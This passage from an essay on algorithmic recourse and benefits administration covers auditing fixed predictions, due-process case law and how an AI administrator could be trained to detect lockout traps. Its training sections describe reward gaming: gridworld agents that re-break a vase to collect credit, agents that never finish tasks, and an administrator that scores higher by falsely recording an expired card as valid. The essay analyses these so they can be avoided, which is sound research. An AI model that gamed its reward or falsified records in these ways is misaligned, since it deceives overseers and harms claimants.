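### When there are too many points to list

An income recorded to the cent has too many possible values for an auditor to list every reachable point. Cheon, Stewart and colleagues instead draw allowed changes at random and run the model on each. If 299 draws all fail, the auditor can report that fewer than 1 per cent of the allowed changes would work, with at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting this wrongly. If exactly 1 per cent of the changes worked, the chance of 299 failures in a row would be 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 0.05.

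A random sample of allowed changes can't prove that a prediction is fixed. If one in a thousand of the allowed changes would get Rosa approved, 299 random draws would find none of them about 74 per cent of the time. Her prediction would then look fixed even though she could change it. An auditor would need a more targeted search before calling her case a trap.

The team used sampling to study a model that predicted whether people released in New York State would be arrested again within three years. The researchers let each person's past arrests fall to zero, a far bigger change than anyone can make in reality. Even so, 17.3 per cent of the people predicted to be rearrested had fixed predictions by the 1 per cent standard. The researchers then relaxed one limit at a time to find the cause. Letting people change their age at release or their record as a drug abuser made the biggest difference,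 so the model's predictions depended more on those features than on criminal history.

Language models add a further difficulty because developers can have them make predictions from past cases in the prompt, without training them on those cases. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, point out that changing these cases can change the decision for the same person. She could do exactly what the agency advised and still be refused because someone had updated the prompt. In a simplified mathematical model, they show that the advice becomes more stable as the number of past cases in the prompt grows. They also show that a single unchangeable feature can still leave some people with no recourse.

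Ordinary models also change when developers retrain them. One response is to recommend only actions that should still work after an update. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) finds that this approach pushes people towards the behaviour of the majority and widens disparities. It proposes that the model's owner share responsibility for keeping advice valid. Several models are often equally accurate, so the owner can choose one under which the advice already given still works.

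### What the lists of possible changes get wrong

These experiments used data on borrowers, offenders and social-media accounts, not benefits records, so their percentages can't be assumed to hold in a welfare office. The method transfers more easily, because a benefits model can also use age, past debts and other facts that people can't change.

A finding that a person has recourse is less reliable than a finding that they have none, because Kothari and colleagues list only limits they consider beyond dispute. They warn that a model can pass the test and still be unsafe. Under these limits, anyone in the Give Me Some Credit data may raise their monthly income from under $3,000 to over $10,000. A person in the German data may add years at the same address, so someone who would have to wait five years counts as having recourse. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) argues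 that a change one person can make may be impossible for another. Circumstances can also shift between two applications, so Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, treat recourse as a series of decisions about the same person under conditions that may differ.

A "no" also depends on the list of what a person can change, and some of its limits look disputable. The German list treats the loan's size and length and the applicant's job as unchangeable. Some people with "no recourse" might have got a smaller loan. The home-equity list also fixes an outside estimate of the person's credit risk, which could well improve as they paid off debts. So the published rates could be too high or too low.

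Cheon, Stewart and colleagues suggest running the test under every plausible list. If a prediction stays fixed under all of them, the disagreement doesn't matter. If it is fixed under only some, the auditor knows which assumption to investigate.

### Should some predictions be hard to change?

If people can change a prediction, cheats can change it too. Kothari and colleagues accept that some predictions should be fixed, such as those that identify malicious accounts on a social network. A benefits agency could say the same about predictions of fraud. If splitting one bank deposit into two lowers a claimant's fraud score, dishonest claimants will learn to split their deposits.

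Cheon, Stewart and colleagues measured how much preventing such gaming reduces the performance of a model that detects automated accounts, or bots, on Twitter. They compared four ways of choosing a model. The last column gives the chance that the model rates a random bot as more likely to be a bot than a random human, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| How the team chose the model | Predictions open to gaming | Ranking accuracy |
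|---|---|---|
| Ignored gaming | 60.0% | 0.763 |
| Used only features that accounts can't change | 0% | 0.570 |
| Tested models against simplified limits | 57.1% | 0.754 |
| Tested models against realistic limits | 9.9% | 0.727 |

Using only unchangeable features stopped all gaming, but it also gave every account a fixed prediction and made the model little better than guessing. A benefits agency that did this would sort claimants by things like age and past investigations, which is how Rosa got stuck. The realistic test removed most of the gaming with a much smaller loss of accuracy. The simplified test was misleading, because it had shown no predictions as open to gaming.

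The objection is persuasive for changes that affect only appearances, such as splitting a deposit. It is much weaker when the agency wants the change. If Rosa reports her wages on time for two years and her score falls, she hasn't tricked anyone. An auditor can therefore run the test twice, once with a list of real improvements, which should be able to change the result, and once with a list of tricks, which shouldn't. Some changes will be hard to classify. For example, a person might move house to get away from an address that looks suspicious, or for unrelated reasons.

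An agency can also keep a fraud score hard to change without making the resulting decision final. If a flag leads to an investigation whose finding overrides the score, an honest claimant can clear the flag by producing evidence that a cheat would have to forge.

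## What an administrator should do when it finds a trap

Suppose an AI administrator checks Rosa's renewal the day before her benefits office would close the case. Her identity card has expired, so the rules call for closure. The administrator also works out that closing the case would leave her with no way to renew the card. What it should do about that depends on an argument with three premises:

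1. An agency answers for the loss of what the law entitles a person to, if it could foresee that its decision would cause the loss.
2. An AI administrator can foresee many of these losses cheaply.
3. No stronger reason for letting the decision stand applies.

If all three hold, the administrator should check for a trap before a decision takes effect. When it finds one, it should use the powers the agency has given it to make sure the person affected can still recover.

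### Does the agency answer for the loss?

The first premise has some support in American constitutional law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City residents challenged the way the city stopped their welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and accepted a written statement, but did not let recipients appear before the official who decided. The Supreme Court held that people who qualify for welfare have a statutory entitlement to it, and that the city had to offer a hearing before it stopped paying. Otherwise an eligible person could lose "the very means by which to live while he waits", and having to search for food and shelter would make it harder to contest the decision to stop the payments.

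Justice Hugo Black objected in his dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it owed nothing. He predicted that officials would respond by investigating applicants exhaustively before admitting anyone. A duty to check for traps could have the same effect if it covered only people already enrolled, so it should also cover refusals of new applicants.

Rosa would have lost even with a *Goldberg* hearing. The New Yorkers said that officials had the facts wrong or had misapplied a rule, but her card had expired. The card's purpose is to prove who she is, and an office that has paid her for years has little reason to doubt that. It is fair to hold the agency responsible for the result if it chose this form of proof in its own manual. A critic could object that the law gives aid only to people with valid cards, so she has lost nothing she was entitled to. That is correct if the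 statute itself requires the card, and the agency can then do little more than use any exceptions in the statute and tell the legislature what the requirement does.

Legislatures also lock people out on purpose. Congress, for example, barred people who fail the Medicaid work requirement from marketplace subsidies by statute. An administrator that treated every lockout as a defect would be overruling elected lawmakers. A lockout is probably intended if the law specifies who is excluded and for how long. It is probably accidental if it appears only when several rules combine, or if the law provides a way back but something else blocks it. A lawyer should decide unclear cases.

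One law can produce both kinds. Congress intended people who fail the work requirement to lose Medicaid, but it didn't enact the trap in which a woman too ill to work needs insurance to get the proof that would keep her insured. Some legislators may have hoped for that result without saying so, but the administrator should still follow the text, because that is what the legislature voted on.

### What foresight costs

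Once someone has written down the rules, a computer can trace one person's next steps in almost no time. Reviewing false alarms takes longer. Suppose an agency closes 100,000 cases a year, and 1,000 of the closures would trap somebody. A check that catches 90 per cent of the traps and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other closures would raise 5,850 flags, 4,950 of them false. If a worker spends 20 minutes on each flag, finding the 900 trapped people would take only 1,950 hours a year, or about one full-time job.

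The second premise fails when a route involves offices whose rules nobody has collected. It's unfair to hold an agency responsible for a combination of rules it had no practical way to discover, but that excuse gets weaker each time the same combination traps someone.

Axios reports that Arkansas introduced its home-care algorithm without projecting how large the cuts would be. The state could have estimated them by running the previous year's clients through the formula and comparing the results. Colin Lecher's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (The Verge, 2018) describes Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy whose care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. In another case, an assessor recorded that a client had no foot problems because the client was an amputee.

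The Arkansas courts stopped the state from using the formula because the state had not given the public proper notice of the new rule. They did not decide whether a state that gave proper notice could make the same cuts.

### Reasons to let a decision stand

Finality has real value. Deadlines let an agency settle its accounts and move on to the next person, and money spent on one case may not be available for another. These considerations prevailed in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), where the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the government could stop George Eldridge's disability insurance before giving him a hearing. The Court weighed three factors:

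- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much another safeguard would reduce that risk;
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

In Rosa's case, the private interest is about as great as it can be, and a check would place little burden on the agency. The second *Mathews* factor, however, concerns wrongful loss, and a court would probably see nothing wrongful in closing a case over an expired card. The test therefore supports a check more strongly when the agency may have made a mistake that the person will soon be unable to contest. The argument for checking Rosa's case has to rest on what a decent agency should do rather than on what the Constitution requires.

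*Mathews* also shows what an individual check could add. The Court accepted that a decision after a hearing took more than a year, but it reasoned that a worker whose benefits were cut off could turn to other aid in the meantime. Supplemental Security Income, one of the main alternatives, used the same definition of disability, so a finding that someone had recovered would normally rule out both. The Court pointed to food stamps and local welfare instead. In dissent, Justice William Brennan noted that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that the family was sleeping in one bed.

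The majority in Mathews v. Eldridge (1976) wrote that procedural rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". At the time, finding the exceptions in advance would have meant investigating everyone. If an administrator can test whether each person's alternatives are really open, the difficulty of finding exceptions becomes a weaker reason to ignore them.

Defenders of the present system can say that appeals already protect people through an impartial officer and a record that both sides can challenge. The *Mathews* figures show how hard that protection is to measure. Claimants won 58.6 per cent of the cases they took to a hearing, but those wins overturned only 3.3 per cent of all denials. In the lower figure, everyone who never appealed counts as correctly refused. Many of them may have been unable to appeal, because appealing takes, in words the Court quoted in *Goldberg*,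 "a degree of security, awareness, tenacity, and ability which few dependent people have".

*Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) cites federal figures showing that in 2023 agencies handled nearly half of SNAP denials improperly or without adequate notice. Better notices would make appeals more useful, and agencies should keep appeals in any case, but an appeal can't help someone like Rosa, who is trapped by a rule that was applied correctly.

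### Six responses, in order of authority

| Response | When it helps | Whose authority it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the way out | A route exists and the person doesn't know it | The administrator's, using advice the agency has approved |
| Extend the deadline | Proof is on its way but will be late | The administrator's, within limits set by the rules |
| Hold the decision | The harm would start before anyone could look | The administrator's, for a fixed period |
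| Refer the case | The answer requires judgement | A caseworker's |
| Waive the requirement | The law allows exceptions | An official with delegated power |
| Report the pattern | The rule will trap others | The rule-maker's |

The administrator should choose the first of these that would get the person out of the trap, and may need to use several at once. Rosa needs a hold and a referral, because there is no route to explain to her and even a year's extension would not bring her closer to getting a card.

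Even explaining requires some authority. In unemployment insurance, federal guidance reserves advice about a claimant's own eligibility for merit staff, who are civil servants hired under rules meant to keep politics out. Ho and colleagues tested five states' generative chatbots and found that they almost always gave such advice when asked. Someone who relies on a wrong answer can lose money. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), a Social Security employee wrongly told a woman that she didn't qualify for a benefit, so she didn't apply. The Supreme Court refused to make the government pay the benefits she had missed.

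An extension suits someone like the passport holder in the earlier example, whose photo ID would arrive 19 days after her cure period ended. SNAP requires agencies to give people at least ten days to produce proof, so an agency has some room to give more.

A hold keeps benefits going while someone reviews the case. At $300 a month per person, holding all 5,850 flagged cases would cost about $1.76 million for a month, or about $290,000 for five days. The length of the review therefore affects the budget far more than the cost of the reviewer does. The agency must also tell people whether they will have to repay the money if they lose, because that debt could become another trap.

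A referral should include the chain of missing documents, the date the harm begins and the change that would break the chain. The reviewer can then check the reasoning in a few minutes without reconstructing it.

#### Waivers and hardship clauses

A hardship clause lets officials depart from a rule when applying it would be unduly harsh. Dutch parliamentarians listed the lack of one among the faults of the childcare-allowance law. American programmes have several such clauses. Social Security may not recover an overpayment from someone who was "without fault" if doing so would defeat the purpose of the law or be "against equity and good conscience". States may exempt up to 20 per cent of families from the federal five-year limit on TANF because of hardship.

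An AI administrator could find people who might qualify for a waiver and start the process without waiting for them to ask. That would make waivers fairer, because they now tend to go to people who have heard of them or have a lawyer. Whether the administrator should also grant the waiver depends on how the clause is worded. It could apply a condition such as "the agency has verified this person's identity within the past two years" on its own, but an official should make and sign any judgement about "equity and good conscience".

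Some people will cheat by falsely claiming that they can't get a required letter, in order to have the requirement waived. The administrator should confirm with the office that issues the letter that the person can't get it, and the agency should investigate a random sample of the waivers it grants. Publishing the conditions for a waiver and applying them to everyone in the same position also addresses much of the worry about unequal treatment.

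During the pandemic, Wisconsin's unemployment agency used a model that could lift a hold on a claim but had to leave possible refusals to staff. Officials credited it with clearing a huge backlog in a month, although Ho and colleagues roughly estimate that it lifted less than a quarter of the holds. State auditors projected weekly error rates between 5.5 and 26.8 per cent and criticised the agency for not monitoring the model's accuracy. A wrongly lifted hold does less immediate harm than a wrong refusal, but it can leave someone with a debt.

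An administrator should report a trap to rule-makers even when a waiver has solved the individual case. If officials quietly waive the card requirement for every hostel resident, nobody will feel any pressure to fix the requirement, and residents will be stuck again when those officials are replaced. A useful report gives the number of people affected, the rules that combine to trap them and the smallest change that would let them out.

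### Why the administrator should not quietly bend the rule

The administrator could also record Rosa's card as valid, which would let her keep her bed without involving a human. But her file would then contain a false statement, and if an auditor found it, she might be the one accused of fraud. A model that does this will probably do it in every similar case, while a clerk would change only a few. The model's choice then amounts to a new policy that nobody adopted and that the people responsible for the rules don't know about.

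AI developers have begun to write this principle down. Microsoft's 37-page draft code of conduct, published in September, is meant to keep humans in control and to guide the company's models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Under the draft, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). In a benefits office, failing the task is safe only if no harm follows when the administrator does nothing. If Rosa's aid lapses automatically on the renewal date, doing nothing will trap her just as closing her case would, so the agency has to make the hold the default.

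A harder objection is that a kind clerk would have bent the rule for Rosa, so replacing the clerk with an AI that never does makes the system harsher. Michael Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) argued that front-line workers such as teachers, police officers and welfare clerks effectively make policy through the choices they make under pressure. Their discretion lets them respond to circumstances the rule-makers didn't foresee, but it also lets them favour easy clients and wear down difficult ones.

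Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein (2019) applied Lipsky's idea to software in *Street-Level Algorithms*. A clerk who meets an unfamiliar case can reconsider what the rule is for before deciding. The algorithms they studied, including YouTube's automated moderation, applied their existing decision boundary, and developers could correct that boundary only after a decision had affected someone. Current language models can reason about an unfamiliar case before they act, which narrows this difference.

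How well they do it in casework is uncertain. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) used language tools to follow cases at a large Canadian child-welfare agency. The tools could help track progress towards a family's stated goals, but they missed the cases that called for a social worker's judgement, where staff most wanted help. The language model was Llama 3.1, which is more than two years old, so a current one might do better.

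Better judgement would still not give the model authority to change a rule. But the objection is right that something is lost when an agency replaces its clerks. The agency should make up for this by writing down the exceptions clerks used to make informally and employing people who can grant them.

### When the reviewer is overloaded or has no power

A referral can fail even if the administrator does everything right. Nevada's unemployment agency uses AI to recommend decisions on appeals, reportedly cutting the time for each from several hours to five minutes. A referee can probably confirm in five minutes that a recommendation follows the rule, but not that the claimant could recover from the result.

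The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2024) warned against a pace that prevents meaningful review and penalising staff who question a system's output, in a voluntary plan for state and local agencies. President Trump revoked the executive order behind the plan in January 2025.

Too many referrals also create a backlog of held cases. The agency must then either keep paying for months or let the holds expire, which makes it look in the file as if somebody reviewed the decisions. It would be safer for the agency to pass an unanswered case to a supervisor before the hold ends, extend the hold once, and publish how often this happens. If the number keeps rising, the agency needs more reviewers or a check with fewer false alarms.

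Other reviewers have time to consider a case but can't grant an exception. Referring Rosa's case to her hearing officer would add a signature without changing the outcome. The administrator's instructions should name someone who can grant an exception or take the case to a person who can.

The EU's AI Act deals with part of this problem. It applies its high-risk rules to AI systems that public bodies use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Developers must design these systems so that a human overseer can understand their limits and override their output. The public body must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

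These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Even once the duties apply, the power to override the system won't be enough for someone like Rosa, because an official who overrides an AI's output must still apply the rule about valid cards unless another law lets them waive it.

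### Three hard cases

#### A lifetime ban for fraud

SNAP bars a person for life after a third finding that they deliberately broke its rules. The ban is a trap as defined earlier, because only a penalty keeps the person from food aid they may need. But Congress created the ban on purpose, so the administrator should neither put it on hold nor look for a way around it.

The administrator should check whether the ban reaches only the people Congress meant to exclude. Some people lose their fraud hearing because they never received the notice. They have 30 days from the written decision to explain their absence, so the administrator should look for returned mail before then, and ideally before the hearing. The ban applies only to the individual, so if the software closes the whole household's case, the administrator should stop the closure so that the children keep the food aid they still qualify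 for.

Congress should decide whether a lifetime ban is too harsh. The agency can help by reporting how many people have one and what the findings against them were.

#### A missed appeal deadline

Social Security generally allows 60 days for an appeal and accepts a late one for good cause, such as serious illness. Suppose a man appeals on day 80, and Medicare records show that he was in the hospital from day 20 to day 70. The administrator should give those dates to the official who can accept the late appeal, but it should not record the appeal as on time.

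If he forgot, the case for finality is much stronger, and the administrator should next check what he has lost. If he can apply again tomorrow, he has lost some months of benefits but isn't trapped. A new application won't fix a final fraud finding and a growing debt, but the agency may still be able to correct its own decision. Social Security, for example, can reopen a disability-insurance decision for any reason within 12 months and for good cause within four years. The administrator should therefore check the agency's power to reopen a decision as well as the claimant's right to appeal.

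#### A rule nobody can satisfy

Suppose a benefits manual requires a stamped wage certificate, but the labour office stopped issuing certificates in the spring. Every application since then has ended in a procedural denial. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed demanding the impossible as one of eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. Few people would defend this requirement, so letting the administrator accept payslips instead may seem reasonable.

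Accepting payslips instead would still be a choice about what counts as proof, and payslips may be easier to forge. The administrator should first confirm with the labour office that nobody can get a certificate any more, because a requirement that nobody has met recently may still be possible to meet. It should then hold all the affected cases, send one of them to a person as an example, and report the problem the same day. If 4,000 people are waiting, individual waivers at 20 minutes each would take more than 1,300 hours, whereas a one-page instruction from the office that wrote the manual could settle every case at once.

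If the certificate requirement is in the statute, only the legislature or a court can remove it. In the meantime, the agency can use any exception the statute allows and keep the cases on hold for as long as the law permits.

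## How an administrator could be trained to look for traps

Before an AI administrator can hold Rosa's case, it has to consider more than her expired card and work out what closing the case would do to her. Nobody appears to have published a system trained to do this, and the closest work addresses other tasks. *Program Synthesis Dialog Agents for Interactive Decision-Making* (2025) presents BeNYfits, a benchmark in which an AI agent questions a person to find out whether they qualify for a benefit. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla's system checks an agency's explanations against the CalFresh regulations. An AI could do either task correctly for Rosa's renewal and still leave her trapped.

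The design below combines parts that researchers have tested separately, mostly in small simulated worlds or on simulated office and shopping tasks. The penalty for lockouts is an adaptation that nobody seems to have tested.

### Penalties for irreversible effects

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour the actions that earn most. The rewards usually leave out most of what people care about. An agent rewarded for crossing a room quickly will break a vase in its path if going around takes longer. Nobody can list every object it shouldn't break, so researchers have looked for a general way to penalise actions that close off possibilities.

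Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract β × d from the reward at each step, where β is a weight and d is the penalty:

d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s in the set S. R(x; y) measures how easily the agent can get from x to y, on a scale from 0 to 1. The current state is sₜ, and s′ is a baseline state. If the agent could reach all ten states of a small world from the baseline but can now reach only seven, d is 0.3.

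They tested the penalty in gridworlds, which are simulated rooms divided into squares. In one, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays permanently, and a slightly longer route pushes it to the side. An older penalty depends only on whether the agent can restore the baseline exactly. That penalty was at its maximum on both routes, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the wrong side of it, so agents trained with it took the shorter route. Relative reachability penalises the shorter route more heavily, because a box in the corner makes more states unreachable, and agents trained with it took the longer route.

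Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of other goals the agent might have had. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives an action a in state s this reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task and λ is the weight. Qᵢ is how much of goal i the agent could still achieve after an action, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The penalty is large if an action raises or lowers the agent's prospects for many goals.

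Turner and colleagues tested the method in five gridworlds, with side effects such as pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person and disabling an off-switch. The full method avoided all five side effects using randomly generated goals. Relative reachability in its original form failed two of the tests, though Turner and colleagues expected it to pass with their choice of baseline and a penalty for gains as well as losses. The full method's agent had a perfect model of its gridworld, and no agency will have a perfect model of its clients.

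When λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task, which in a benefits office would mean never closing a case. Finishing ends every chance of achieving the other goals, so the fraction in the formula equals 1 and the reward for finishing, 1 − λ, is negative.

The relative reachability penalty counts only the states that the agent itself can reach. Attainable utility preservation also protects the agent's own options, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out. An administrator that closes Rosa's case loses none of its own options and moves on to the next file, so a useful penalty has to measure Rosa's options.

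Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, built a reward of this kind. When the agent's last step takes it to state s′, it receives:

α₁r₁ + γα₂ Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, V(s′) is how well somebody else could do starting from s′, and P(V) is the probability that V is the right estimate. The factor γ discounts later rewards, and the weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and other people's prospects count, respectively.

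The main test, Craft-World, contains a small trap. Two agents each have to build a box in a factory that has only one key. In one version, both agents work at once, and the first also receives the second's reward multiplied by α₂. When α₂ was zero, the first agent left with the key and scored −24, while the second could never finish and scored −123. Once α₂ exceeded about 0.011, the first agent returned the key on its way out. Such a small weight was enough because returning the key lowered the first agent's score by only one point and raised the second's to −33. When α₂ was above 1, the first agent waited and let the second go first, which left their total score unchanged.

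In the version that gives the reward at the end, the agent is penalized for the harm it leaves behind only when it finishes, so it may get more total reward by never finishing. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this incentive disappears if finishing is possible, every step carries a penalty and later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) has a related goal and rewards language-model assistants for increasing a person's control over what happens next. But Krakovna and colleagues had warned that measures of control can miss a loss when a new option replaces the old one. Someone who lost food aid but gained access to a job-search website might be no worse off by such a measure.

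### Language-model agents and actions they can't undo

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) described these penalties as limited to simple settings such as gridworlds. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since applied Turner and colleagues' idea to language-model agents by having several overseers score each proposed action against a cautious default. Other researchers use a simpler approach, checking whether an action is reversible before the agent takes it.

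*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written table of which actions reverse which. The system looks for a sequence that would undo the proposed action, scores the sequence by its weakest step and blocks the action if the score is below 0.8. Across six models and three simulated customer-service jobs, the check improved average task scores in 8 of 18 combinations. It helped weaker models with airline bookings but often lowered scores for stronger models and on retail tasks. Task scores don't measure the harm a check prevents, but the lower scores show that blocking actions can interfere with useful work.

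Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort 536 tools that agents use into five classes of reversibility. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft labels. In a benefits office, one label per tool wouldn't be enough anyway, because the same command closes every case, and the closure is a nuisance for someone with a passport but permanent for Rosa. Waghmare and Sufi also found that restoring a saved file can erase work done in the meantime. Similarly, reopening Rosa's case after a month would restore her record, but not a bed that the hostel had given to someone else.

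An administrator has to check for traps before it acts. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) found that software could accurately predict which situations in simulated robot tasks were irrecoverable, but that recovery succeeded mainly when the robot could avoid the trap. Language-model agents don't always look ahead. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe models that were supposed to cancel a flight and rebook, but cancelled it before finding out there was no suitable replacement. An administrator could make the same mistake by closing a case and only then identifying and documenting the resulting trap.

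An agency can also make the action easier to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's own context, which software can always roll back, from its effects on the world, which may be permanent. If the agency reinstated anyone who returned within 90 days, using their old documents, closing Rosa's case would do much less damage, even if developers had trained the administrator badly.

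### Adding the chance of lockout to the reward

An administrator's score for a decision could be:

score = C − w × max(0, p₁ − p₀)

C is 1 if the rules allow the decision and 0 if they don't. p₁ is the person's chance of eventually being locked out after the decision, p₀ is the chance under a baseline, and w is the weight. The penalty applies only to people who need the aid and could otherwise qualify for it, so the administrator isn't penalized for removing someone whose income is too high.

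In the monthly model used earlier, someone under review has a 16.1 per cent chance of ending up locked out, and someone cut off has a 28.6 per cent chance. Suppose the baseline is staying under review and w is 0.8. Closing the case raises the chance of lockout by 0.125, so a correct closure scores 1 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.90. A hold that the rules allow leaves the chance unchanged and scores 1. Approving the renewal against the rules scores 0. The administrator therefore learns to hold the case when the rules allow it and to close the case when the rules require it.

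The weight should stay below 1 so that any lawful decision scores higher than any unlawful one, since a chance can't rise by more than 1. With a weight of 10, closing this case would score −0.25, and the administrator would score higher by falsely recording Rosa's card as valid. Turner and colleagues' agents stopped finishing their tasks at the same threshold because the penalty for finishing had become larger than the reward.

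A low weight is still not a complete safeguard. If the administrator is only 95 per cent sure that the rules allow a hold, holding has an expected score of 0.95, which is higher than the 0.90 for a closure that is certainly lawful. It would be safer to have ordinary software block forbidden actions, with the penalty used only to rank the remaining ones. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* also recommends a firm limit over a penalty, but its limit protects the person and takes priority over every other goal. An agency can't give that protection the same priority, because legislatures intend some lockouts.

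The score is also only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it. In the earlier example, half of the people in the programme could never pay the fee for a replacement card. For them, moving from review to cut-off raises the chance of lockout from 56.3 to 100 per cent, a rise of 43.8 points rather than 12.5. An administrator trained on the average would not learn to be cautious enough with people who can't pay.

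### Why "doing nothing" is the wrong baseline

Turner and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing, which is sensible if doing nothing is harmless. But in many agencies, benefits end if nobody processes the renewal. The baseline then includes the harm that the penalty is supposed to prevent, so the administrator receives no penalty for closing the case. The table shows how the score for closing depends on the baseline, again with a weight of 0.8.

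| Baseline | Chance of lockout under the baseline | Rise if the case closes | Score for closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person stays under review | 16.1% | 12.5 points | 0.90 |
| Nobody acts and the renewal lapses | 28.6% | 0 | 1.00 |
| The agency renews the aid | 10.7% | 17.9 points | 0.86 |

Krakovna and colleagues recognised this problem. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing would cause a crash that spills any coffee in the car, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling it. They suggested using a better default action, such as following the road, but noted that defining one for every task is hard.

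Their gridworlds show what can go wrong with other baselines. In one, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Agents that compared the world with its starting state took the sushi off the belt, because eating it would be an irreversible change. In an agency, that baseline would penalize the administrator for an eviction it played no part in. In another gridworld, the agent earned a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. When the baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents saved the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break. An administrator could earn credit for renewing Rosa's aid, then end it a month later without penalty, because in the baseline she would have lost it anyway.

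*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that letting language-model agents quit selectively makes them safer. In a benefits office, that works only if someone else picks up the case before the deadline. Otherwise, quitting has the same effect as doing nothing.

A better baseline is whichever lawful action leaves the person with the lowest chance of lockout. If the rules allow a hold, the penalty for closing the case is 0.10, as before. If they require closure, the administrator is not penalized for closing the case but still has to report the rule. This baseline also removes any reward for bending a rule, because at least one lawful action always gets the full score.

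It doesn't stop the administrator from holding a case forever. A small penalty for each day of delay would, in line with Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues' proof. A five-day hold that prevents a penalty of 0.10 is worthwhile only if the delay penalty is less than 0.02 per day, so developers have to set the delay penalty and the weight together. Limiting the number of holds would also help.

### Four ways to build the ability

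The score defines good decisions but doesn't specify how a language model should learn to make them. The approaches below need different data and fail in different ways, and developers can combine them.

| Approach | What it needs | Main ways it can fail | Closest tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written principles | A short text and practice cases | Good reasoning followed by the usual decision | Safety policies for chatbots |
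| Annotated case histories | Cases followed up after closure | Missing unfamiliar traps; copying old blind spots | Small models on office and shopping tasks |
| Practice in a simulated agency | A rule engine and simulated people | Approving everyone; never closing a case | Mathematics, coding and reasoning tasks |
| A checking tool | Rules from every office involved | Missing rules; ignored results | Benefits questions and simulated shopping |

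#### Written principles

A developer could write a principle such as "before closing a case, work out what the person would need to return and whether they can get it", and train the model to reason about it. In its work on deliberative alignment (2024), OpenAI trained models to recall and apply written safety policies, which reduced both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. This approach needs the least data, and officials can read and debate the text. But a principle doesn't contain the licensing office's rules, and if it is as vague as "avoid trapping people", the model can follow it most easily by approving everyone.

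A model may also reason well and then act out of habit. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026), a fine-tuned model had to put two cellphones in a safe. It restated the task correctly, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as the task that this one replaced had required. An administrator could likewise describe Rosa's trap accurately and still close her case. Circular requirements may cause particular trouble, since *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) reports that language models treat unresolved circular dependence as a contradiction. Rosa's requirements don't contradict each other, because anyone with a valid card can meet them all.

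#### Annotated case histories

Fine-tuning on past cases would show the model what real files look like, but finding enough traps would be hard. In the earlier example, 1,000 of an agency's 100,000 yearly closures trapped somebody. Finding all 1,000 by spending 20 minutes reading each file would take about 33,000 hours, or 17 people working for a year. The files also end at closure, so someone would have to find out what happened next.

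Developers can fill some of the gap with generated pairs of cases. Liu and colleagues built a program that writes a task an agent should carry out, then changes one detail so that the agent should stop. Three reviewers rated 94 to 98 per cent of a sample as well designed. In a benefits version, two people could have the same expired card and receive the same notice, but only one would have a passport. The model would have to learn what makes a case a trap, because it couldn't use the notice to tell the two cases apart.

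In *Small agents should know what their tools do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) show how narrow such learning can be. They fine-tuned small models to ask before taking irreversible actions in a simulated office. Across 498 tasks, their main model made 94 unconfirmed deletions, messages and similar actions before training and none afterwards. In an online shop with unfamiliar tools, however, the original model made 7 such mistakes in 547 tasks, while the versions fine-tuned only on good examples made between 19 and 64. Describing each tool's effects in the training data gave the lowest of these figures, which was still worse than no training. An administrator trained to spot traps involving expired cards might similarly miss one involving a bank account.

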